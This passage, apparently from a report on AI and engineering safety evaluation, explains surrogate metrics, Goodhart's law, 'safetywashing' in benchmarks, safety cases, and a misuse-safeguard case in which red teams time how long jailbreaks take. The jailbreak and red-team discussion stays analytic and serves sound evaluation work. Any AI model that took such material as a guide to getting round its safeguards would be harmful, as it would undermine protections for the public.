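Whether a surrogate is valid therefore depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, recall might serve to compare two detectors in the same car, but it can't serve to compare two sets of brakes, because better brakes prevent collisions without changing recall.

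Even a sensible surrogate may be hard to define. Prentice discusses using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer to evaluate screening sooner than counting deaths would allow. If the definition is too narrow, some women outside it will still die of breast cancer, and screening may change the number of those deaths. A definition that is too broad groups together women with very different risks, and the proportion at each level of risk may change with screening.

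Molenberghs et al. (2002) object that the criteria are difficult to verify, and that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for outcomes with two possible values. Verification is difficult partly because the equation requires a difference of exactly zero, which no study can establish. In the worked example, if 100 people in each group had a good surrogate, researchers would expect about one case of harm without the intervention and two with it, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. A study large enough to detect the difference would already have measured the outcome, so the surrogate would save effort only if the finding carried over to later treatments.

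The definition also covers only whether a treatment has an effect, not how large the effect is. Prentice limited it this way to make it easier to apply. Berger (2004) points out in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that if a better surrogate value is not itself a benefit to patients, we have to ask to what extent an improvement in it implies an improvement in the outcome.

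### Comparing effects across trials

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) extended Prentice's approach, and statisticians later began to combine several trials. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues) analyses five schizophrenia trials and reports separate results for individuals and for trials. The individual-level results show whether people with better surrogate values have better outcomes, while the trial-level results show whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Extra heartbeats predicted outcomes well for individuals, but encainide and flecainide reduced extra heartbeats and made outcomes worse.

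The simulated driving study by Schreier and colleagues similarly compared detectors and found that those with higher average precision caused fewer collisions. This result is better evidence for using average precision to choose a detector than a finding that cars tend to hit the people they fail to detect.

But each trial provides only one data point. With five trials, even a correlation of 0.9 between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. Researchers also have to measure the true outcome in every trial, which they hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. And a new treatment may have side effects that none of the earlier ones had. A detector that found more pedestrians but took half a second longer might not follow the pattern that Schreier and colleagues found.

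### The Texas City refinery explosion

A metric can also measure one kind of harm well while people use it as evidence about another. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the 2007 report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

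BP's main safety metric was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, with a death counted the same as any other injury. Most workplace injuries have simple causes such as falls, so the rate depends largely on how people carry out everyday tasks. Preventing explosions and chemical releases, which engineers call process safety, depends more on work such as inspecting pipes and repairing instruments.

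In July 2004, the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. But hazardous material escaped from equipment 607 times in 2004, up from 399 in 2002. BP tracked these incidents but did not use the count to manage the refinery. The injury rate was the only safety metric in the bonus scheme for 2003–2004. Managers had removed the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula in 2003, and the share of these tasks completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

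BP's executives decided against intervening further at the Texas City refinery because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

BP then set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP, like other companies, had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. In a passage quoted by Izundu, the panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was good enough.

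An invented refinery with 2,000 full-time workers shows why the injury rate was so uninformative about explosions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries from everyday accidents | 20 | 10 |
| Injury rate per 100 workers | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of an explosion that kills 15 people | 1% | 5% |
| Expected deaths from explosions | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The second year has a 95% chance of passing without an explosion. If it does, the refinery will look twice as safe in the records, even though the expected number of deaths from explosions is five times as high.

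Besides the injury rate, the CSB blamed cost-cutting, faulty instruments and the placing of occupied trailers close to hazardous equipment. Managers also had other warnings. A safety plan written eight days before the explosion predicted that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. It also warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences, so the injury count may have been too low. A better metric would have made the danger harder to overlook, but reducing the danger would still have required paying for repairs.

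The industry did change its metrics. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in 2025, describes a 2007 guide to process safety metrics and a 2010 industry standard, API RP 754. The standard includes lagging indicators, which measure past failures, and leading indicators, which measure whether precautions are in place, such as whether inspections happen on time. It sorts them into four tiers, two suitable for public reporting and two for internal use. The 2021 edition requires companies to weight incidents by severity.

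It is harder to tell whether the new metrics prevented explosions. The Texas Tribune counted at least 64 energy company employees and contractors killed in the decade before the Texas City explosion and at least 58 in the decade after it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the standard came out only halfway through the second decade. EHS Today reports that the CSB still found a similar focus on injury rates at BP and its drilling contractor before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

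### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Making a metric a target, as BP did when it paid bonuses for a low injury rate, can weaken the metric's connection with the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

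Regressional Goodhart happens because a metric is never perfectly correlated with the goal, so the highest scorer is usually not as good as its score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot on 200 harmful prompts, and every version would refuse 95% of such prompts in the long run. The luckiest version will probably refuse about 98% of the 200. If the developer tests that version on new prompts, its score will probably fall back towards 95%.

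In the *extremal* form, the metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A carmaker can raise its detector's recall by accepting less certain detections, and at first this may prevent collisions. Recall reaches 100% if the detector reports a pedestrian everywhere, but then the car either never moves or has to ignore its detector. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sudden.

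Causal Goodhart arises when the metric and the goal are correlated but changing the metric does not change the goal. Refineries with few injuries might also have few explosions, because good managers prevent both. Handing out non-slip boots would lower the injury rate without making an explosion less likely.

In the *adversarial* form, people exploit the metric for their own ends. A developer who wants high adversarial accuracy can test against weak attacks, or make the known attacks fail without making the model robust. Many defences that failed in re-tests had inflated scores for these reasons, although this doesn't show that their developers meant to mislead anyone.

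Pushing a metric too far can be useless or actively harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed, especially on how common very large gaps are. If very large gaps are common enough, a search for the highest score will tend to find cases where the metric is badly wrong rather than cases that best serve the goal.

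### Safety scores and general capability

More capable language models do better on many tests, including some that developers cite as evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely capability and safety scores are related. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the combination that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They then adjusted the safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score.

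| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups equally in decisions | 0.332 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 |
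| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks dangerous biological knowledge | −0.875 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a developer could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model, and then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. One of their examples is half of the BBQ bias benchmark, which BBQ's creators included only as a comparison for the other half. The comparison half has a correlation of 0.768 with capability, but Google DeepMind and others have cited it as a safety metric.

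The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of property. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common metric, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.201. The reason is that the Brier score adds a term for accuracy to the term for calibration. For a model that is right with probability *a* and always states confidence *c*, it is

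$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

where lower is better.

If a model always reports the same confidence, its Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus its accuracy times its error rate. Model A is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence, so its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time and reports 80% confidence, so its score is 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. Lower scores are better, so Model B scores better even though it is less well calibrated.

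Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B is not, but B has a much better Brier score. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

Like the heart drugs, greater capability can also improve a metric while increasing risk. It raises a model's truthfulness score but also gives the model more of the dangerous knowledge that WMDP tests for. A developer who tracked only truthfulness would miss the added risk of misuse.

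A safety score can still be right when it correlates closely with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicines, its users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still correlate with capability, and in that case they advise researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. Their correlations therefore help to judge whether a developer has done more for safety than make its model more capable, but not whether a particular safety claim is true. A weak correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because, as they point out, a benchmark that gave random scores would also have one.

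The estimates are also rough. For Discrim-Eval, the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.64 if the 26 models count as independent, so the true value could be well above the 0.4 that Ren and colleagues use as the cutoff for a low correlation. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open-weight models of the time. A range this wide tends to raise correlations, so the link could be weaker among leading models of similar capability.

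All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and there is good reason to recalculate the figures before applying them to 2026 models. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, an older test of deliberately difficult language questions, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but its correlation with capability had reached 0.815 by the time of their study. They recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report this correlation, and that developers reassess existing benchmarks as training methods change.

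### When an imperfect surrogate is good enough

Developers can reasonably reply that an imperfect surrogate is often the best measure they have. Nobody can wait for a series of refinery explosions to find out which precautions work. Prentice similarly explains that medical researchers use surrogates because a trial that waits for a rare or distant outcome may be too large or too slow to run.

The reply fails if better evidence was available. BP did not need to rely on injury rates, because it was already counting releases of hazardous material, which can lead to an explosion. For the heart drugs, a trial that measured deaths was feasible and produced a clear result after an average of ten months' follow-up. The laboratory trials of uplift show that researchers can sometimes test what people do with a model instead of relying on its written answers.

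If there is no better evidence, much depends on how likely the intervention is to cause harm by a route that the surrogate doesn't capture. In the worked example, the better surrogate values are worth 0.4 percentage points and the side effect costs 1 point. If *q* is the probability that the side effect exists, the expected change in harm, in percentage points, is

$$-0.4 + q \times 1$$

The intervention is worthwhile on average if *q* is below 40%. A developer can argue that *q* is low if earlier changes of the same kind had no such side effects, or if someone has looked for them using a method that would probably have detected them and found none. The argument is weaker for a new kind of change, such as giving a chatbot tools that let it act on its own, because earlier experience may not apply.

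Acting on an imperfect metric is also easier to justify when people can later find out that they were wrong and reverse the decision. Test-track ratings were a reasonable basis for introducing emergency braking, partly because researchers could compare crash rates afterwards and discover that the systems did little on dark roads. The justification is weakest when the first sign of error would be a disaster.

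Even the best available evidence may be too weak to justify the intervention. If *q* were 50%, the intervention would raise expected harm by 0.1 percentage points, even if no better metric existed.

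## How to state the link in a safety argument

The developer has to write down how an imperfect metric supports the claim before anyone can judge whether the metric is good enough for a decision. Educational testers have long faced this problem because people draw large conclusions from a single exam score.

The testing theorist Michael Kane developed a method for this in articles published between 1992 and 2013. The author writes an interpretation/use argument, which states what a score means, what people will use it for, and each step from a student's answers to the decision. One of Kane's examples is an algebra test that decides whether a new college student can start calculus or needs a remedial course first. The argument has four steps:

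1. **Scoring.** The markers apply the right rules, so the score reflects the student's answers.
2. **Generalisation.** The student would get a similar score on another set of questions of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation.** The score reflects the algebra that the student will need in the calculus course.
4. **Decision.** Students below the pass mark do better if they take the remedial course first.

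The decision step needs its own evidence. Test scores might predict calculus grades very well, but the remedial course could still be useless. The fourth premise of a safety argument, that the measured property governs harm, raises the same difficulty. Scoring corresponds to the first premise, while generalisation and extrapolation cover much of the second and third. No step covers later changes, so a developer who borrows the scheme has to add the fifth premise.

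Kane's method makes it harder to defend an ambitious use with evidence for a modest one. A college that has written down all four steps can't answer a complaint about placement by showing that the marking was accurate. But the method gives no standard for how much evidence a particular decision needs.

### Diagrams and confidence arguments

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim, called a goal, goes at the top, and the author breaks it into smaller goals until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test report. Other boxes give the context, the assumptions and the strategy for each breakdown. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014.

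*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, uses the example of an insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Below it are goals for each hazard, including too much insulin, too little insulin, electric shock and infection. A developer who followed this structure would have to say which hazard a metric is relevant to. However, by drawing a line between a test report and a goal, the developer only asserts that the report is sufficient, without giving a reason.

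Hawkins and colleagues therefore add a separate confidence argument. The safety argument's author marks each line in the diagram and has to give a sceptical reader grounds for accepting that step, list the remaining doubts, and explain why they are tolerable. For a piece of evidence, the author has to show that the result is trustworthy and that it is the right kind of evidence for the claim.

It is usually easier to argue that a measurement is trustworthy than that it supports the safety claim. For the invented pedestrian detector, the manufacturer could check the labels and confirm that the detector found 1,900 of the 2,000 people. It would be much harder to explain why finding people in photographs shows that the car will avoid hitting them. Salay and colleagues give such an explanation in their integration safety case, which works from missed frames to crashes.

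A confidence argument can still contain poor reasons. One doubt in the insulin pump example is that patients might modify the pump, so that the design documents no longer describe it. The reply given is that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. The lack of reports is weak evidence unless someone was looking for tampering. Hawkins and colleagues leave experts to judge when a doubt is tolerable, and accept that a large safety case may have too many steps to justify every one.

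### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, splits the use of evidence into a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful" (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). For the detector, the measured claim is that it found 1,900 of 2,000 labelled pedestrians in a set of photographs. The useful claim might be that it finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. Whoever writes the safety argument has to justify the step from the measured claim to the useful one.

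Their example from the Second World War shows why it matters to state exactly what data describe. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes returning from combat to decide where to add armour. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the figures described only planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

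Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three types. The examples here are for the detector.

| Type of defeater | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Police records show that these cars often hit pedestrians |
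| Undermining | The evidence | The labellers overlooked people behind parked vans |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The detector finds people, but the car brakes too late |

For each defeater, the author has to show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt and state in the safety case why it should not change the decision. The method can't guarantee that the author has thought of every serious defeater.

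Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, add that good evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One way to measure this compares the probability of seeing the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if the claim is false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

A test result is almost worthless as evidence of strong safeguards if weak safeguards would produce it nearly as often. Suppose a model refuses 98% of an old, public set of harmful prompts. A model with strong safeguards has a 95% chance of doing this well, but a model with weak ones has an 85% chance, because the test has become easy. The ratio of these chances is about 1.1, so a reviewer who began 50% confident in the safeguards should now be 53% confident. Now suppose a skilled team spends 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards and fails. If the chance of this is 60%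 with strong safeguards and 10% with weak ones, the reviewer's confidence should rise from 50% to 86%.

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements such as "low" and "high". Even without numbers, the question shows which evidence a developer would probably have obtained whether or not the claim was true.

A single confidence score for the whole argument is less useful. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to count how many of the listed defeaters the author has resolved. An author who has resolved 8 of 10 could raise the score to 18 of 20 by adding and resolving ten trivial ones, leaving the two serious ones unresolved. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 more elaborate proposals, which calculate confidence with probabilities, and found that all of them could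 give implausible results.

Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a passing threshold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied it to a safety case about cyberattacks and concluded that developers have to choose their own thresholds for each decision.

### Safety performance indicators

An argument written before release can become false later. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes a separate argument about safety in operation, linked to the relevant points in the original. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which connect data from use to particular claims.

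*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured value with a threshold and a link to one claim in the safety case. The percentage of objects a camera misses is a metric but not yet an indicator, because whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives.

If the value crosses the threshold, the indicator becomes false and so does its claim. The developer then has to find out what was wrong with the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists possible responses, including a software update, a lower speed limit, a smaller operating area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

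Ratiu and colleagues accept the objection that an indicator can stay true while its claim is false. For example, suppose a developer claims that its fleet has at most one incident of some kind per 100 million km, and sets the indicator to become false if four or more happen over that distance. The numbers below assume that incidents are independent.

| True rate per 100 million km | Chance that the indicator becomes false |
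|---|---|
| 1 (the claim is true) | 2% |
| 2 (the claim is false) | 14% |

If the true rate is double the limit, the indicator still has an 86% chance of staying true over the first 100 million km. A lower threshold would catch more false claims but also cause more false alarms. If a single incident made the indicator false, this would happen 63% of the time even with a true rate exactly at the limit. Koopman therefore warns that one such incident does not necessarily invalidate the safety case, and recommends looking for trends across the fleet.

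An indicator can also miss a problem because it measures the wrong thing, so UL 4600 requires leading indicators as well as lagging ones such as crashes. For example, an indicator based on injuries would have missed Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses.

Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. For example, if a crash happens and none of the leading indicators had become false, the developer knows that the indicators are inadequate. But the developer learns this only after the crash, and the paper does not test the idea on a real fleet. Indicators are a good way to find out that a claim has failed, but the developer still needs other evidence to believe the claim in the first place.

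### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to use safety cases too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could argue that its AI assistant adds little risk of large-scale harm. The safeguards include refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes, then estimates how much the extra effort would reduce the number of successful attempts to cause harm.

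The time it takes to extract a harmful answer is a better basis for this argument than the refusal rate, because a user can try again after a refusal. A 98% refusal rate may hardly matter if each harmful answer takes a minute to extract, whereas many people might give up if it takes a week.

The model calculates risk as expected damage per year:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once with the protected assistant and once without any assistant, and the difference is the added risk. (The printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one. This appears to be a mistake, since the model defines a separate curve for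 that case.)

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| Time people are willing to spend | Expert estimate |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Expert estimate, informed by tests of the model |
| Number of harmful requests people make per day | Expert estimate, informed by tests of the model |
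| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurements, adjusted and extrapolated |

The red team's work therefore supplies only one of the seven inputs. An invented example shows how much the others matter. Suppose 10 people a year each spend 12 weeks on an attempt, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Without the assistant, 0.1% of attempts succeed. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, so 12 weeks with the protected assistant achieve as much as 6 weeks with the unprotected one. Experts estimate a 0.3% chance of success after 6 weeks with the unprotected assistant.

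Risk without the assistant = 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 units a year.
Risk with the protected assistant = 10 × 1,000 × 0.003 = 30 units a year.
Added risk = 30 − 10 = 20 units a year.

If the tolerable limit is 25 units, the assistant passes. But if the experts had guessed 13 attempts a year instead of 10, the added risk would be 26 units and the assistant would fail with the same red-team results.

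Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when the conclusion depends on its details. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They list only expert assessment as evidence for some of the safety case's other claims, such as the claim that the test requests are representative. Still, critics can replace any guess they doubt, as with the copyright calculation by Yu and colleagues.

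To deal with later changes, the developer in the example keeps the red team working after release and has one month to respond if the estimated risk is rising towards the limit. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and Clymer and colleagues accept that the approach does not work for harms that someone could cause within days or with only a few requests.

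### The wider system

Feakins and colleagues criticise the way researchers have adapted safety cases to frontier AI. They argue that these cases tend to justify releasing a model on the grounds that tests of the finished product found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. They also point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

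The criticism applies only partly to the misuse example. Clymer and colleagues plan for testing and changes after release, and they state many of the steps between the red-team results and the claim. But they take the trained model as given and discuss removing dangerous material from the training data only in an appendix. Including decisions about training data could strengthen the safety case, since a model that never learned how to do something dangerous would be less of a threat if its filters failed.

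Habli and colleagues propose a safety case for the whole system in which people use a model. It links arguments about ethics, the system and the model, and they derive the model's requirements from hazards in the wider system. In one example, a satellite uses a neural network to detect wildfires, and the hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To address this hazard, the system must detect at least 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres, and send an alert within three hours of a fire starting.

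The recall requirement in this example has a stated purpose, and its time limit accounts for delay, which recall leaves out. A late alert might be useless even if it counts as a detection. The author still has to explain why 95% is enough, which the example leaves to a confidence argument. The author would also have to address fires that the instrument doesn't capture elsewhere in the safety case, because the requirement excludes them.

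A frontier AI safety case that uses the York approach still contains guesses. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the field doesn't yet have the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Listing the hazards would also be much harder for a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes than for a single-purpose satellite.

### Rewriting a claim about refusals

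These tools can improve a claim such as "the model refuses 98% of harmful prompts, so misuse risk is low". Suppose the developer is worried about one dangerous laboratory task. It could begin by replacing the conclusion with a narrower claim:

"Until 30 June 2027, version 3 of the model, used through our chat service with its filters on, raises a novice's chance of completing this task within eight weeks by less than 10 percentage points, compared with using the internet alone."

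The new claim names a version, a type of user, a task, a comparison and an end date. The table lists the five premises and, for each one, the evidence the developer would need and a defeater the developer would have to answer.

| Premise | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The count is correct: the model refused 980 of 1,000 prompts | Two experts read the other 20 responses and a random 200 of the refusals | Some responses begin with a refusal and then give the information |
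| The refusal rate reflects a tendency to withhold dangerous help | The model also refuses reworded requests, and answers harmless ones on similar subjects | The model reacts to alarming words and helps when users avoid them |
| The test resembles use | The prompts include long conversations, and a red team attacks the actual service | Users can split a task across several accounts |
| Refusing these requests limits what novices can do | A randomised trial compares the protected service with the internet alone | The 2% of requests that the model answers include the steps novices most need help with |
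| All of this still holds after changes | The developer repeats the prompt test every week and the red-team test after each update | Someone publishes a new jailbreak |

Most of the support for the claim now comes from the trial, and the developer should make the claim only if the upper end of the trial's 95% interval is below 10 points. The weekly refusal rate is a useful indicator for a narrower claim, that the filters still work as well as they did during the trial. The developer could set the threshold at 35 answered prompts out of 1,000. If the model still answered 2% of such prompts on average, the weekly count would exceed 35 by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks. If that average doubled to 4%, the count would exceed 35 in about three weeks out of four.

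The developer also needs to say in advance when it will withdraw the claim. It could do so if the indicator becomes false, if anyone finds a method that reliably gets the model to help with the task, or if the developer changes the model or filters without repeating the tests. It would then block requests on the subject until it had new evidence. If none of these things happened, the claim would expire on 30 June 2027.

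Even this version does not show that misuse risk is low. If 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a rise of almost 10 points could nearly triple their chances. To infer risk from uplift, the developer would also need to estimate how many people will try and how much harm a success would cause.

The developer might prefer a limit of 2 points, but the evidence would be much more expensive. Active Site's laboratory trial had about 77 people in each group, and its 95% interval ended at about 7 points, so a trial of that size can support a limit of 10. To have a good chance of supporting a limit of 2, the developer would need about 1,500 people in each group, assuming 5% of each group succeeds. At Active Site's cost per person, that trial would cost around $37 million.

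### Recall and adversarial accuracy

The same approach works for the other two metrics. The table's original claims are that a car is safe because its detector has 95% recall and that an image filter is secure because it has 64% adversarial accuracy.

| | Pedestrian detector | Filter for banned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On lit streets at up to 40 km/h, this version of the car stops for a pedestrian crossing ahead in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches | Using attacks known in January 2027, a person with 100 tries gets a given banned picture past this version of the filter less than 5% of the time |
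| Evidence for the link | Checked labels, misses counted per person, and tests of the whole car with varied pedestrians and clothing | Attacks designed for this filter, including cropping and redrawing, with people checking that the altered pictures are still banned ones |
| Withdraw if | The car fails to stop in testing or on the road more often than the claim allows, or the developer changes its hardware or software without a new test | A new attack works on 5% or more of pictures, or the developer retrains the filter without a new test |

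To support the first claim with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 independent test approaches without a failure. The second claim has a date because new attacks may appear later. Blocking a picture at the filter reduces harm only if people can't easily see it elsewhere on the service, so the developer would also need evidence about that.

### When the safety case becomes a formality

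The main argument against safety cases is that the people who write them often want to conclude that the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) identifies confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice, along with arguments written after the design is finished and safety cases that are only paperwork. In 2006, a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

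Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team would need only one strong defeater to succeed, whereas the original team has to answer them all. The idea still needed evaluation in 2020. It could fail if both teams work for the same managers and face the same deadline, or share a mistaken assumption.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more broadly that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but it doesn't show that companies under pressure to release a model will follow it.

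In the refusal example, writing out the premises showed that the developer needed a trial, which the 98% figure had made easy to overlook. But a developer who couldn't afford the trial could write "expert assessment" in that row, and the table would look just as complete. Reviewers can guard against this by asking, for each entry, whether the developer could easily have written the same thing if the claim were false.

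## How to test the link before and after release

A reviewer can spot a weak reason by reading a safety case, but checking whether the link holds requires tests that the metric would probably fail if the link were false. The table lists six, roughly in increasing order of the resources they need.

| Test | Premises it checks | Result that would count against the link |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the metric with other metrics | It reflects the property named | It agrees more closely with measures of something else |
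| Score systems whose safety clearly differs | It reflects the property named | The less safe system scores just as well |
| Repeat and reword the test items | The count is correct; it reflects the property named | Results change between runs or wordings |
| Hire independent attackers | It reflects the property named; the test resembles use | They succeed within their budget |
| Try the whole system with realistic users | The test resembles use; the property governs harm | A better score brings no better outcome |
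| Compare scores with recorded harm | The same two, and that the link holds after changes if the comparison continues | Systems with better scores cause as much harm |

### Agreement with other metrics

Two tests of the same property should rank systems in a similar order, and tests of different properties should agree less. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both checks for 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety. They ran 53 language models, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the results depended on how models formatted their answers.

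Capability benchmarks correlated well within their groups, although reasoning benchmarks correlated about as closely with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Safety benchmarks often correlated poorly within their groups. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that ranks high on one refusal benchmark may rank low on another. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since a safety concept can have several parts. But a developer who cites one refusal benchmark can't assume that another would support the same claim.

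To check a single benchmark, they compared how closely it agrees with two groups:

$$\text{relabelling statistic} = \text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with the other group} - \text{mean } |\rho| \text{ with its own group}$$

where ρ is the rank correlation. A positive value means that the benchmark behaves more like the other group. The accuracy score of the BBQ bias benchmark had a value of 0.15 when they compared reasoning with bias (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

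Two tests can also agree because they are scored the same way. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement. A developer should therefore look for agreement with a test that uses a different format and a different kind of judge.

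This check takes little work because Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a developer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results. It can expose a mislabelled metric, but it can't show that a metric is right, because two benchmarks may agree only because they share the same flaw. The analysis also didn't control for general ability, which may account for many of the correlations.

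### Systems whose safety clearly differs

A developer can score a model with its safeguards on and again with them off. If the score hardly changes, it doesn't measure the safeguards. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a failure of this kind from a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

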